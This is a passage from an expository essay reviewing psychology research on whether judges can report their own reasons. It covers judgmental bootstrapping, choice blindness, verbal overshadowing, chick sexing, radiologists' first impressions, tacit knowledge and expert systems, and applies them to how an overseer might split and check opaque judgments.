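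The question about weights is also ambiguous. A judge may be reporting how much a cue matters to her in general, while a fitted weight measures how much it changed the verdicts on these particular cases. If all eight reports had been well written, the regression would have found no effect of prose, however much the reader cares about it.

Reilly and Doherty tried an easier test in 1989, and again in 1992 in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. They showed each person several sets of fitted weights, including that person's own, and asked them to pick out theirs. People did much better than chance, and better than their stated weights suggested they would. One reason may be that recognition requires less precision. Someone whose fitted weights are 70%, 20% and 10% might state them as 50%, 30% and 20%. The main weight is off by 20 points, but the stated weights are still much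 closer to the right set than to another person's 20%, 30% and 50%. So a judge who struggles to describe her reasons might still pick the right description from several that someone else has prepared.

### Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

In judgemental bootstrapping, researchers fit a model to someone's verdicts and then use it to judge new cases in that person's place. The model is based only on the cues and the judge's verdicts, not on what actually happened in the earlier cases, yet it is often more accurate than the judge. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, found 11 studies that compared the two. The model was more accurate in eight, less accurate in one and about equal in two. In one of these studies, 98 graduate students predicted the first-year grades of 110 others, and every student was less accurate than the model of their own verdicts.

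The model's advantage is consistency, as Kuncel and colleagues argued for hiring formulas. Let R be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the model's. Then

r(judge) = R × r(model) + √(1 − R²) × r(rest),

where r(judge) and r(model) are their correlations with the truth, and r(rest) is the correlation with the truth of whatever the model leaves out of the judge's verdicts. Suppose that R is 0.8 and r(model) is 0.5. If the rest is random, the judge manages only 0.4. If the rest contains real insight that the cues do not capture, she can do better than the model, and a correlation above about 0.17 is enough. In most of the 11 studies, what the models left out evidently did not help the judges that much.

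The model's correlation with the judge, R, is its fidelity in the sense of the four tests. A model with perfect fidelity would be exactly as accurate as the judge, so any gain in accuracy must come from cases where the two disagree. Adjusting a set of sub-questions until it reproduces every one of a judge's verdicts will reproduce her random errors too. It is better to match her general policy and then look at the remaining disagreements, some of which may be cases where she noticed something important. Paul Meehl called the information behind such cases "broken leg cues". Armstrong's example is a racehorse with a broken leg, which a person at the track can see but a formula based on past races would miss. He knew of no study in which missing such cues had been a serious problem, though they may be too rare to have much effect on a correlation.

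Bootstrapping cannot correct a bad policy. In a 1917 study by Hughes, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the harvest. They largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical expert reproduced their ratings closely, but the model's predictions had little relation to the actual yield. The model did show that the experts gave too much weight to the length of the ear. In a later study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated 0.49 with how suspicious a patient was, but actual assaults correlated −0.03 with suspiciousness. The psychiatrists would still have made this mistake if they had applied their policy with perfect consistency.

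Only one study went against bootstrapping. It covered 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli army, and a model of an interviewer did slightly worse than the interviewers (a correlation of 0.216 against 0.230). The interviewers had given higher ratings to independent-minded men, but the researchers measured success by the absence of disciplinary offences. Armstrong notes that there is no reason to expect independent-minded men to commit fewer offences.

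Researchers can also build the model from the weights a judge states. In the ellipse study from Dawes's comparison, six people judged each ellipse by its size, shape and colour, and their judgements had an average correlation of 0.84 with the correct values. Models fitted to those judgements and models built from the people's stated weights both reached 0.89. Since exact weights matter so little, a rough self-report can be good enough if it includes the right cues. Identifying the right cues is harder than estimating their weights. An interviewer may believe she is assessing job skills when an applicant's accent or looks also influence her, which is why Armstrong recommends testing cues that the expert does not mention.

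### Reasons that had nothing to do with the choice

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often have no access to the causes of their judgements. In their best-known study, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right, and 12 percent chose the pair on the far left. None mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected their choice.

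People also reported influences that had not affected them. In another experiment, a power saw made a noise outside while students watched a film. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but more than half of those who heard it said that it had. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by asking what would plausibly have caused it, much as an outsider would. Such an explanation is correct when the real cause is obvious.

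The stocking study is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effect is visible only in the group. If position had no influence, about 25% of the shoppers should have chosen each pair. The actual figures could result if position changed the choice of only about one shopper in five, so most of the denials may have been true. The study still shows that the shoppers who were influenced by position could not say so.

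Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a more direct way to catch people giving false reasons, in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the 15 trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed the switch at once in about 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% even counting every later expression of suspicion. In the other trials with a switch, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had chosen was not wearing any.

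This effect is known as choice blindness. The researchers found few differences in detail, emotion or certainty between the reasons people gave for their real choices and the reasons they gave for choices they had not made. This does not show that the reasons people give for their real choices are false, but it does mean that an overseer cannot tell from how fluent or specific a reason sounds whether it influenced the verdict.

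Sometimes people cannot give any reason for a judgement. In an unpublished study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students called it wrong and mentioned risks such as birth defects or emotional harm. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out, many admitted that they could not explain their verdict but refused to change it, a response the researchers called moral dumbfounding.

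Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) disputed this interpretation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*. Many of their participants did not believe the story's claim that the siblings would come to no harm. These people had a reason, but the interviewer had refused to accept it. When the researchers excluded everyone who had such a reason, almost nobody left counted as dumbfounded. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) replied in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason on a questionnaire is weak evidence that it produced the verdict. Many people who endorsed the principle about harm did not mention it themselves, or did not apply it to other risky activities.

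The dispute is hard to settle because someone who recognises a reason as their own may have had it all along or may have just adopted it. The same doubt applies to using recognition to find a judge's criteria. The regression provides an independent check on the reader's reasons for their ratings, but a single verdict on one story gives no pattern to compare with the reason.

### When people do know their reasons

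In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed conditions under which self-reports are reliable. People can report the thoughts that pass through their attention during a task, and they do this best by thinking aloud as they work or, if the task is short, by reporting immediately afterwards. They cannot report steps that never reach attention, such as those involved in recognising a word. When asked why they did something, especially long afterwards, they may fill the gaps with general theories about how people behave.

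These conditions explain several of the failures. The shoppers had presumably never thought about position, so they had nothing to remember. By contrast, people who multiply 12 by 17 in their heads can report that they thought of 170 and then of 34. Likewise, a judge should be able to report the intermediate conclusions she consciously reached, even though she cannot explain how she reached each one.

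People's reports should then be relatively accurate when they weigh attributes consciously, and recent evidence supports this. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent or two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. Participants then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For the reader and her three cues, the same calculation gives −0.58.

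Many people chose on a single attribute, which made their weights easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without them. Morris and colleagues also allowed for other shortcuts, such as counting how many attributes favour each option. Only 40% of participants fitted the weighted sum that earlier studies had assumed everyone used, so some of the poor insight those studies found may have come from using the wrong model. People knew less about their method than about their weights. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

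To test whether people were just inferring their reasons from their choices, the researchers showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' reports had average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Observers could therefore infer much from the choices alone, but the people who had made them knew something more. Morris and colleagues think this extra knowledge probably came from introspection, though they allow that people might also have drawn on private knowledge of their habits.

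The results surprised specialists. When the researchers described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists, the scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. However, the task was unusually favourable to self-knowledge. It listed the attributes in a table, and the instructions told people from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. The reader of a research report has no such table, and nothing prompts her to count polished prose among the attributes she is weighing.

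Accuracy also varied between people, from near perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as insightful on questionnaires were no more accurate than others. An overseer therefore cannot tell which judges know their own reasons by asking them, but could have each judge rate some test cases and compare the judge's stated weights with the weights fitted to those ratings.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, found more modest agreement. They had 239 people choose among three houses 14 times, report their weights, and do the same again with different houses a day or two later. For each attribute, they compared stated and fitted weights across people, and the average correlation was 0.54 the first time and 0.53 the second. (This is a different calculation from that of Morris and colleagues, who compared the attributes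 within each person, so the figures are not directly comparable.)

The repetition allowed them to ask which set of weights predicts new choices better. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Weights from the first session | Choices in the first session | Choices in the second session |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the person's choices | 93% | 84% |
| Stated by the person | 82% | 82% |

The fitted weights predicted the choices they were fitted to far better than people's stated weights did, but they predicted new choices only slightly better. The stated weights were also more stable between the two sessions, with an average correlation of 0.76 compared with 0.47 for the fitted ones. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that the correlation for the fitted weights would have been about 0.75 if people had applied the same preferences both times, so a large part of the instability came from inconsistent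 choices. When a stated weight disagrees with a fitted one, the person may be describing a stable preference that she does not always act on, and her description can be as informative about what she values as her choices are.

### Explaining can change the verdict

So far, the judge has reached a verdict first and explained it afterwards. Decomposition usually has the judge assess the parts first, which can change the verdict. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to poor. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the tasters, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was only 0.11.

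Wilson and Schooler think people concentrate on reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and then adjust their preferences to fit. If so, the stated reasons match the verdict only because giving them changed it, and a high correlation between the two would be misleading evidence that people have insight into their own judgements.

Their second experiment is closer to decomposition. Students chose university courses after reading evaluations by people who had taken them. Some students analysed their reasons, while others considered how much each piece of information made them want to take each course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the choices of students who did neither. The second group also distinguished less between good and bad courses, perhaps because considering every detail gave minor points too much influence.

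A student who prefers a different jam from the experts has arguably made no mistake. Wilson and colleagues' *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993) addressed this objection by measuring how satisfied students were with a poster they had chosen to take home. Those who had analysed their reasons were more likely to choose a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and some weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice on average. The analysis had apparently led them away from what they liked.

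Having to explain can also help. In 2011, Mark Fox, Anders Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that people performed better on average when they had to describe or explain their thinking, while thinking aloud had practically no effect. Many of the tasks were problems with a correct solution, where an explanation can expose a mistake. Liking a jam involves no steps to check, so giving reasons may mainly draw attention to whatever is easiest to say.

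Faces are another case where words capture only part of what a person knows. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who had done an unrelated task. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing. More than 30 laboratories later repeated the experiment for a joint report by Alogna and colleagues (2014). The difference was 4 points when people described the robber straight after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, and 16 points when they waited 20 minutes and wrote the description shortly before the line-up.

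The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on timing. Because the robber was present in every line-up, the results don't show whether describing him made people worse at recognising him or more reluctant to pick anyone. An overseer who wants both a verdict and its reasons can record the verdict first, as Singer and LeMahieu recommend for essays. The explanation then can't change the recorded verdict, though it may still be invented, like the praise for the earrings.

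## Where splitting stops in perception and expert skill

A judge who has run out of reasons has not necessarily run out of parts. Simon's cook could not say how she timed a dish, but someone who watched her for long enough might have worked out which cues she was using. When people say that a judgement cannot be split any further, they may mean any of three things:

- Limit of report: the judge cannot name any further steps.
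- Limit of analysis: nobody has found further parts, with or without the judge's help.
- Limit of accuracy: further splitting is possible, but it adds more error than it removes.

A judgement can reach one of these limits long before the others. Outfielders who use the gaze heuristic have reached the limit of report but not of analysis. Recognising a bus in a picture is at the limit of accuracy, because people would make more mistakes if they did a program's calculations themselves. The limit of analysis is always provisional, since someone may later find a new part.

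### Sexing chicks

Egg producers want to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching, before spending money on feeding the males. The obvious differences appear only about a month later, so professional chick sexers open each bird's vent and look at a structure the size of a pinhead. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for roughly half a second. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that they claim they often have no idea how they decide.

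Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to identify what expert chick sexers look at. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 photographs on and off for almost twenty years without seeing what distinguished the sexes. The two researchers then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that a small bump bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference between the sexes.

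They put this on a single page of instructions, which took about a minute to read. People with no experience classified 60.5% of the photographs correctly before reading it and 84% afterwards. Others who took the test twice without instructions did slightly worse the second time. Five professionals averaged 72%. After reading the instructions, the novices also tended to struggle with the same photographs as the professionals, and the correlation between the two groups' scores on each photograph rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

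The novices had not become professional chick sexers. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and the professionals had never worked from pictures. With a live chick, professionals can press on the bump and watch its shape change. The job also requires dexterous hands. Some professionals already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so the skill could be partly put into words, although none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training.

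The study is therefore about the limit of report, and it is a good example of analysis getting past it. The instructions split "is this chick male?" into "where is the bump?" and "does it bulge?" People cannot explain how they see a bulge either, so the limit has only moved down a level, but almost anyone can answer the question it now falls on. Biederman and Shiffrar think the choice of feature matters because a bulge looks like a bulge from almost any angle, whereas people are slow and inaccurate at judging lengths or degrees of curvature.

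The rule does not cover some rare types in which the bump is misleading. Sexers estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy but several years to reach their best, largely because they had to learn these types. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers recognise each type by features that matter only for that type. An album of labelled pictures might teach the types much faster, but it would be a long list of exceptions rather than a simple rule.

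### A suspicious mammogram

Radiologists sometimes feel that a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, looks bad before they have found anything wrong in it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed radiologists each image for half a second, asked how abnormal it looked, and had them mark the abnormality on an outline of the breast. The researchers measured performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling normal images from abnormal ones.

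For single breasts, d′ was 1.16, or about 72% correct if a radiologist misses abnormal images as often as she raises false alarms. Yet the radiologists located the abnormality no better than chance. Their judgements of whether an image was abnormal were also better than chance (d′ = 0.59, or about 62% correct) for the healthy breasts of women who had cancer in the other breast, where there was no lesion to locate.

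Evans and colleagues also tested what the impression depends on. It persisted when the left and right breasts in a pair came from different women, so it does not require comparing a woman's two breasts. It was almost uncorrelated with how dense the tissue looked. In another experiment, d′ was 1.06 for unaltered images, 0.79 when only fine detail remained and 0.26 when only coarse structure remained, which suggests that the radiologists were responding mainly to fine texture.

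This texture seems to carry some information throughout the breast. When the researchers showed small patches without a lesion, each about an eighth of a breast, d′ was between 0.33 and 0.40. If eight patches gave independent evidence and the radiologists used all of it, they would reach

d′(whole) = √8 × d′(patch) ≈ 0.9 to 1.1.

The radiologists who saw whole healthy breasts scored only 0.59. The patches probably contain much of the same information, so the sum of eight patch ratings would be less reliable than it looks.

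Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, dispute the claim that radiologists detect masses without any idea where they are. They showed 12 experienced readers each image for a quarter of a second. When the readers correctly reported a mass, they clicked on it about 35% of the time in breasts with little dense tissue and 11% of the time in dense breasts, where chance was 4.4%. Many of the wrong clicks were close. Allowing a margin around the mass raised the figure for dense breasts to 20%, against 9% by chance.

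Lucky guesses can also look like detection without location. Suppose that 20 images contain a mass and a reader sees the mass and its location in 10 of them. If she says "mass" for 30% of the images in which she sees nothing, she will be right about three more without knowing where the masses are. In the dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more such cases than they expected from guessing, though there were too few for a reliable test. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* supports their view with evidence that radiologists take in the position of a lung nodule in an image they see for only a fifth of a second.

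This criticism is convincing for visible masses but cannot explain the results for healthy breasts. It also does not easily explain why radiologists' impressions were better than chance on mammograms taken before any cancer was visible, as *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) found. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* suggests that there may be two kinds of first impression, one that guides the eyes to a place and one that comes from the image as a whole. More time does not seem to let radiologists break the second kind into a list of features. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, the signal was about as strong with unlimited viewing as with half a second.

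The radiologists had reached the limit of what they could report, but computers have since taken the analysis further. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression*, averaged the half-second ratings of 13 readers on 4,191 images and calculated 130 statistics of brightness and texture for each image. Given one image from the quarter rated most suspicious and one from the quarter rated least suspicious, a model built on these statistics would rank them correctly about 79% of the time. Separating these two groups is easier than predicting every rating, and the model predicts the readers' impression rather than the presence of cancer. The most useful statistics, such as the skewness of the brightness values, are also poor leaf questions for a person, who could not answer them by looking.

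Averaging was necessary because individual impressions are inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 readers rated the same 160 images twice, at least a month apart. Readers' median agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.48 on weighted kappa, and agreement between readers was 0.31 on a similar scale. A single doctor's first impression can therefore contain real information about cancer and still be a poor basis for a decision about an individual patient.

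### Learning a category without a rule

The novices in the chick study learned from a description, but people can also learn to classify from examples alone, if they are told only each example's category. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 people without medical experience over nine sessions, telling them after each image whether it was abnormal but not why. Twelve improved on every type of mammogram, including those without a visible lesion, though they had lost much of the improvement a week later. In *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 novices acquired a similar ability with microscope images of tissue.

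In these studies, nobody could have written down the rule that the participants were learning. Laboratory experiments on category learning avoid this problem because the experimenter invents the rule. In a common design, people see a patch of stripes that vary in thickness and tilt and assign it to category A or B. If every patch with thick stripes belongs to A, most people soon discover the rule and can state it. The experimenter can instead measure thickness x and tilt y on scales from 0 to 10 and use the rule

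A if x > y, otherwise B.

After hundreds of examples with feedback, people can often do well at classifying striped patches by a rule that compares stripe thickness with tilt. No ordinary phrase expresses that comparison, and people struggle to describe the rule or describe a simpler one that would not produce their answers. They have reached the limit of what they can report, even though the experimenters knew the full rule from the start.

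Gregory Ashby and colleagues proposed in 1998 that the two tasks use different learning systems. One tests rules a person can put into words, and the other gradually links regions of possible stimuli to responses. Ashby, Shawn Ell and Elliott Waldron reported evidence for this in 2003. When they swapped the response buttons after training, people who had learned a rule that combined two dimensions did worse, but people who had learned a simple rule did not. This would be expected if the first group had partly learned which hand to move.

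Robert Nosofsky, Roger Stanton and Safa Zaki replied in 2005 that the combined rule is also more complicated. They found that swapping the buttons could also hurt performance on verbal rules when the task was demanding enough. If they are right, the difference comes from how difficult the rules are, and a single system might explain both results.

In a second line of research, people predict imaginary weather from up to three cards out of a set of four, each of which makes rain more or less likely. In 1994, Barbara Knowlton, Larry Squire and Mark Gluck found that patients with amnesia at first learned this about as well as healthy people, which suggested that the learning did not depend on conscious memory. But in 2006, David Lagnado and colleagues asked people during the task how much they were relying on each card, and their answers matched their predictions quite well. Earlier researchers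 may have underestimated what participants knew because they asked too late or too vaguely.

The dispute affects how much an overseer can learn by asking better questions. If a separate system did the learning, the judge may never have had a rule to report, but if one system did it, the judge might be able to give a useful answer straight after each case. Either way, the experimenter can recover much of the rule from the pattern of the judge's choices.

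### Parts that people do not judge independently

People may be unable to judge one part of a case without being influenced by another, even when they can name both. The psychologist Wendell Garner called dimensions separable if people can easily attend to one at a time, as with size and brightness. He called them integral if people cannot easily do this, as with pitch and loudness or the saturation and brightness of a colour.

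*The processing of facial identity and expression is interactive* describes Garner's test, in which people quickly sort stimuli by one dimension, such as the saturation of colour patches. In one set of trials the brightness stays the same, and in another it varies independently of saturation. If the dimensions are integral, this irrelevant variation makes people slower or less accurate. People often do better when brightness varies together with saturation. According to *Stereotypical Processing of Emotional Faces*, researchers need agreement from other kinds of test, as well as interference, before calling dimensions integral.

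One such test uses ratings of similarity. According to *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions*, different formulas describe the psychological distance between two stimuli. If they differ by a on one dimension and b on the other, then

distance = a + b for separable dimensions, and

distance = √(a² + b²) for integral dimensions.

If two objects differ by 3 on one dimension and 4 on another, adding the differences gives 7, while the Euclidean distance is 5. Asking about each dimension separately and adding the answers would therefore match people's overall impression for separable dimensions but overstate the difference for integral ones, so the rule for combining the answers has to suit how people perceive the dimensions.

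Integral dimensions are still real to the people who perceive them. *The Rapid Synthesis of Integral Stimuli* points out that people find it easier to sort colours by saturation or by brightness than by an arbitrary mixture of the two. Researchers disagree about how to interpret this. Robert Melara and colleagues challenged the traditional view that people process such stimuli as wholes and only occasionally analyse them, while *Processing Integral Dimensions* defends it. Interference between the dimensions can also depend on how they are presented. It disappeared when Ray Hyman and Arnold Well put the saturation and brightness information on separate colour chips in 1968.

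Faces are harder to separate into parts. Andrew Young, Deborah Hellawell and Dennis Hay (1987) joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the top half. People took longer when the halves lined up to form a new face than when the researchers shifted one half sideways. In a 1993 study by James Tanaka and Martha Farah, people learned a set of faces and later had to pick out, for example, one man's nose. They did better when they saw the two possible noses in his face than when they saw the noses alone. The advantage disappeared for upside-down faces, scrambled faces and houses.

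These face studies bear on how accurate split judgements can be. Showing the nose alone removes information that people use to recognise it, but showing the whole face lets the eyes and mouth influence their answer. An assessor scoring an essay's argument may face the same choice between seeing the part alone and seeing the whole, though experiments on faces cannot settle this. If she reads the whole essay, her scores for separate criteria will probably share errors.

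### How large is a step?

Chess gives some idea of how much a person can take in at once. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to set up the pieces from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. The master lost his advantage when the pieces stood on random squares, so it came from recognising familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, and not simply from a better memory. The beginner saw single pieces. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin later estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such patterns.

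Ericsson and Simon's account of self-reports explains why these groups are hard to describe. When a player recognises one, only the result reaches her attention. A beginner may think "the bishop attacks the knight, and the knight protects the pawn", and can report these steps. With practice, the same relations become one familiar pattern, which is a larger cognitive primitive, and the intermediate thoughts no longer occur. Experts can therefore be worse than recent learners at naming the steps in a task, even though they perform it better.

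Nobody has measured a general, natural unit of judgement that would tell the designer of a decomposition how small to make the pieces. Three possible measures give different results.

A chick sexer judges a chick's sex in about half a second, whereas Chase and Simon's chess players had five seconds to look at a board. Chase and Simon treated a pause of more than two seconds between placing pieces as the boundary between chunks. That threshold suited their task, but the size of the chunks also depended on how many pieces a player could hold in one hand. When Fernand Gobet and Simon repeated the experiment on a computer in 1998, masters' chunks were considerably larger.

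Information is no better as a general measure, because the amount in a chess position depends on what the person already knows. If all combinations of 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares were equally likely, naming one piece and its square would take log₂(12 × 64) ≈ 9.6 bits, and 16 pieces would take about 150 bits. But a master knows that some arrangements are common and others almost never occur, so the same position contains much less new information for him.

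Practice changes how much a person can take in in one step, and it does so separately for each skill. The chess master who took in 16 pieces from a real game did no better than the beginner when the pieces were placed at random. A designer therefore has to test a leaf question on the people who will answer it and see how often they are right, because a time limit or maximum length cannot determine how large the question should be.

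### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. Cyclists stay upright by steering in the direction they are falling, and for a given lean, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this, and learning it would not enable anyone to ride.

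Polanyi concluded that explicit knowledge always depends on tacit knowledge. A person who has a rule still has to recognise when it applies, and a further rule for that would raise the same problem. He also thought that attending to the parts can destroy the whole, as when a pianist stumbles because she is thinking about her fingers. His argument is mainly about the person who performs the skill. It gives good reason to expect that every decomposition will reach a point where that person cannot describe the judgement any further, but it does not show that an outsider will fail to find more parts or that the remaining judgements will be unreliable.

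The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge according to why people have not made it explicit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he calls it relational when someone could have stated it but did not, perhaps to keep it secret or because they did not realise that others needed it. In the 1970s, he studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with people who had already built one, partly because the papers left out some important details, such as the length of a wire. The shape of the bump on a chick seems to be knowledge of this kind.

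Collins calls the ability to balance on a bicycle somatic tacit knowledge. It is hard to put into words because of how human bodies and brains work, but scientists can describe it and engineers can build machines that balance. Riding in traffic also requires knowing what drivers in that country expect and when it is acceptable to bend a rule. Collins calls this collective tacit knowledge. He holds that people acquire it only by living in a society, and that it is the one kind nobody knows how to make explicit. Language models have since picked up many social conventions from text, which weakens the claim that only participants can acquire such knowledge. The models did not learn the conventions from a written list, though, so their success is not evidence that anyone can spell them out.

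If the research report left out a fact about how the experiment worked, that fact would be relational knowledge, and the reader could ask for it. Her sense of what specialists would accept as adequate evidence is closer to collective knowledge, and a longer list of sub-questions is much less likely to capture it.

### Rules for expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to turn expert judgement into rules on a large scale. They built expert systems, programs that reasoned with hundreds of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". They usually got the rules by interviewing a specialist, running the program on real cases and asking her what it had got wrong. The specialist would often notice an exception she had not mentioned, and the programmers would add a condition. Carlson's interview worked similarly, since he could point to the right place and recognise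 the right sketch before anyone had stated the rule.

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN to recommend antibiotics by applying rules. In a 1979 evaluation, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable 65% of the time, compared with between 42.5% and 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Ten cases is a small sample, but the rules clearly captured a good deal of medical skill.

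Getting rules out of experts was slow, and in 1977 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called it the field's bottleneck. The rules could also leave out the reasons behind them, as William Clancey found when he tried to use MYCIN to teach medical students. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight, but the program did not contain the reason, which is that the drug can stain developing teeth. A doctor needs that reason to judge when to break the rule, as they might for a child with a dangerous infection and no alternative treatment.

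An expert system can therefore include knowledge that experts don't state unprompted and still leave out some of what they know. Anyone can confirm that the program followed its rule at each step, but checking that the rule is right for an unusual patient takes knowledge that the rule does not contain.

### Choosing where to split

People also need to decide which smaller problems to create. Correa, Ho and colleagues studied this in route planning in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2022). Suppose you want to walk from work to a post office but have never taken that route. If you know a café on the way, you can make it a subgoal, planning a route to the café and then another from there. This may make the walk slightly longer, but it makes planning easier.

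In their model, the value of a plan is

value = −(number of steps) − (time spent planning),

and a good set of subgoals has the highest average value over all the journeys that someone might make. A rough calculation shows how large the saving can be. If every junction leads to three new ones and the destination is ten junctions away, a search that tries every route reaches 3¹⁰ = 59,049 endpoints. With a known halfway point, two searches of five junctions reach 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

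Whether splitting a problem saves time depends on how the person searches. Someone who wanders at random will often reach the destination without passing the halfway point, so making them go there first takes longer on average. Here the limit on splitting is one of efficiency rather than accuracy, but in both cases the right place to stop depends on who answers the sub-questions.

Correa and colleagues tested the model with 806 people on 30 networks sampled from a set of 11,117. The model fitted people's subgoals better than two rival theories of how an ideal planner would divide the task. A simple rule of thumb called betweenness centrality fitted best. It selects the places that lie on the largest share of shortest routes between other places, such as a bridge that many journeys cross. The model helps explain why this rule works, because passing through such a place usually adds few steps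 and saves a lot of planning.

The result is encouraging for amplification, which needs people to come up with useful sub-questions themselves. But people know from the network which moves are possible, and they can easily check whether they have reached a subgoal. A reader splitting the question of whether an experiment is relevant has to work out the possible sub-questions, and may not be able to tell whether answering one has brought her closer to a verdict.

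## How to test an answer its giver cannot explain

A reader who calls an experiment "fairly relevant" but cannot say why has given an opaque answer. If nobody can split her question any further, other people have to decide how far to trust her without seeing her reasoning. They can check how often she has been right before, show her the same case again, or ask other judges, but some kinds of error can pass all of these tests.

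### A track record with prompt feedback

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition. Gary Klein began by studying people with good intuition, the commanders of firefighting crews. He expected them to compare two plans before acting, but they usually thought of only one, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Daniel Kahneman began with his own failure as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he still felt certain.

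Kahneman and Klein tried to map their disagreement in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) and found that they mostly agreed. They argue that an intuition deserves trust only when the situation offers valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The person need not be able to name the cues. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that such expertise develops only under specific conditions.

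Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. By contrast, share traders can learn little from years of experience, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

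Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Even experts are good at only some of their tasks. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A judge's track record is therefore a reason to trust her answers only to the kinds of question it covers. Her confidence is a poor substitute for a track record, because people tend to feel confident when their information fits together, whether or not it is any good, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make someone very sure.

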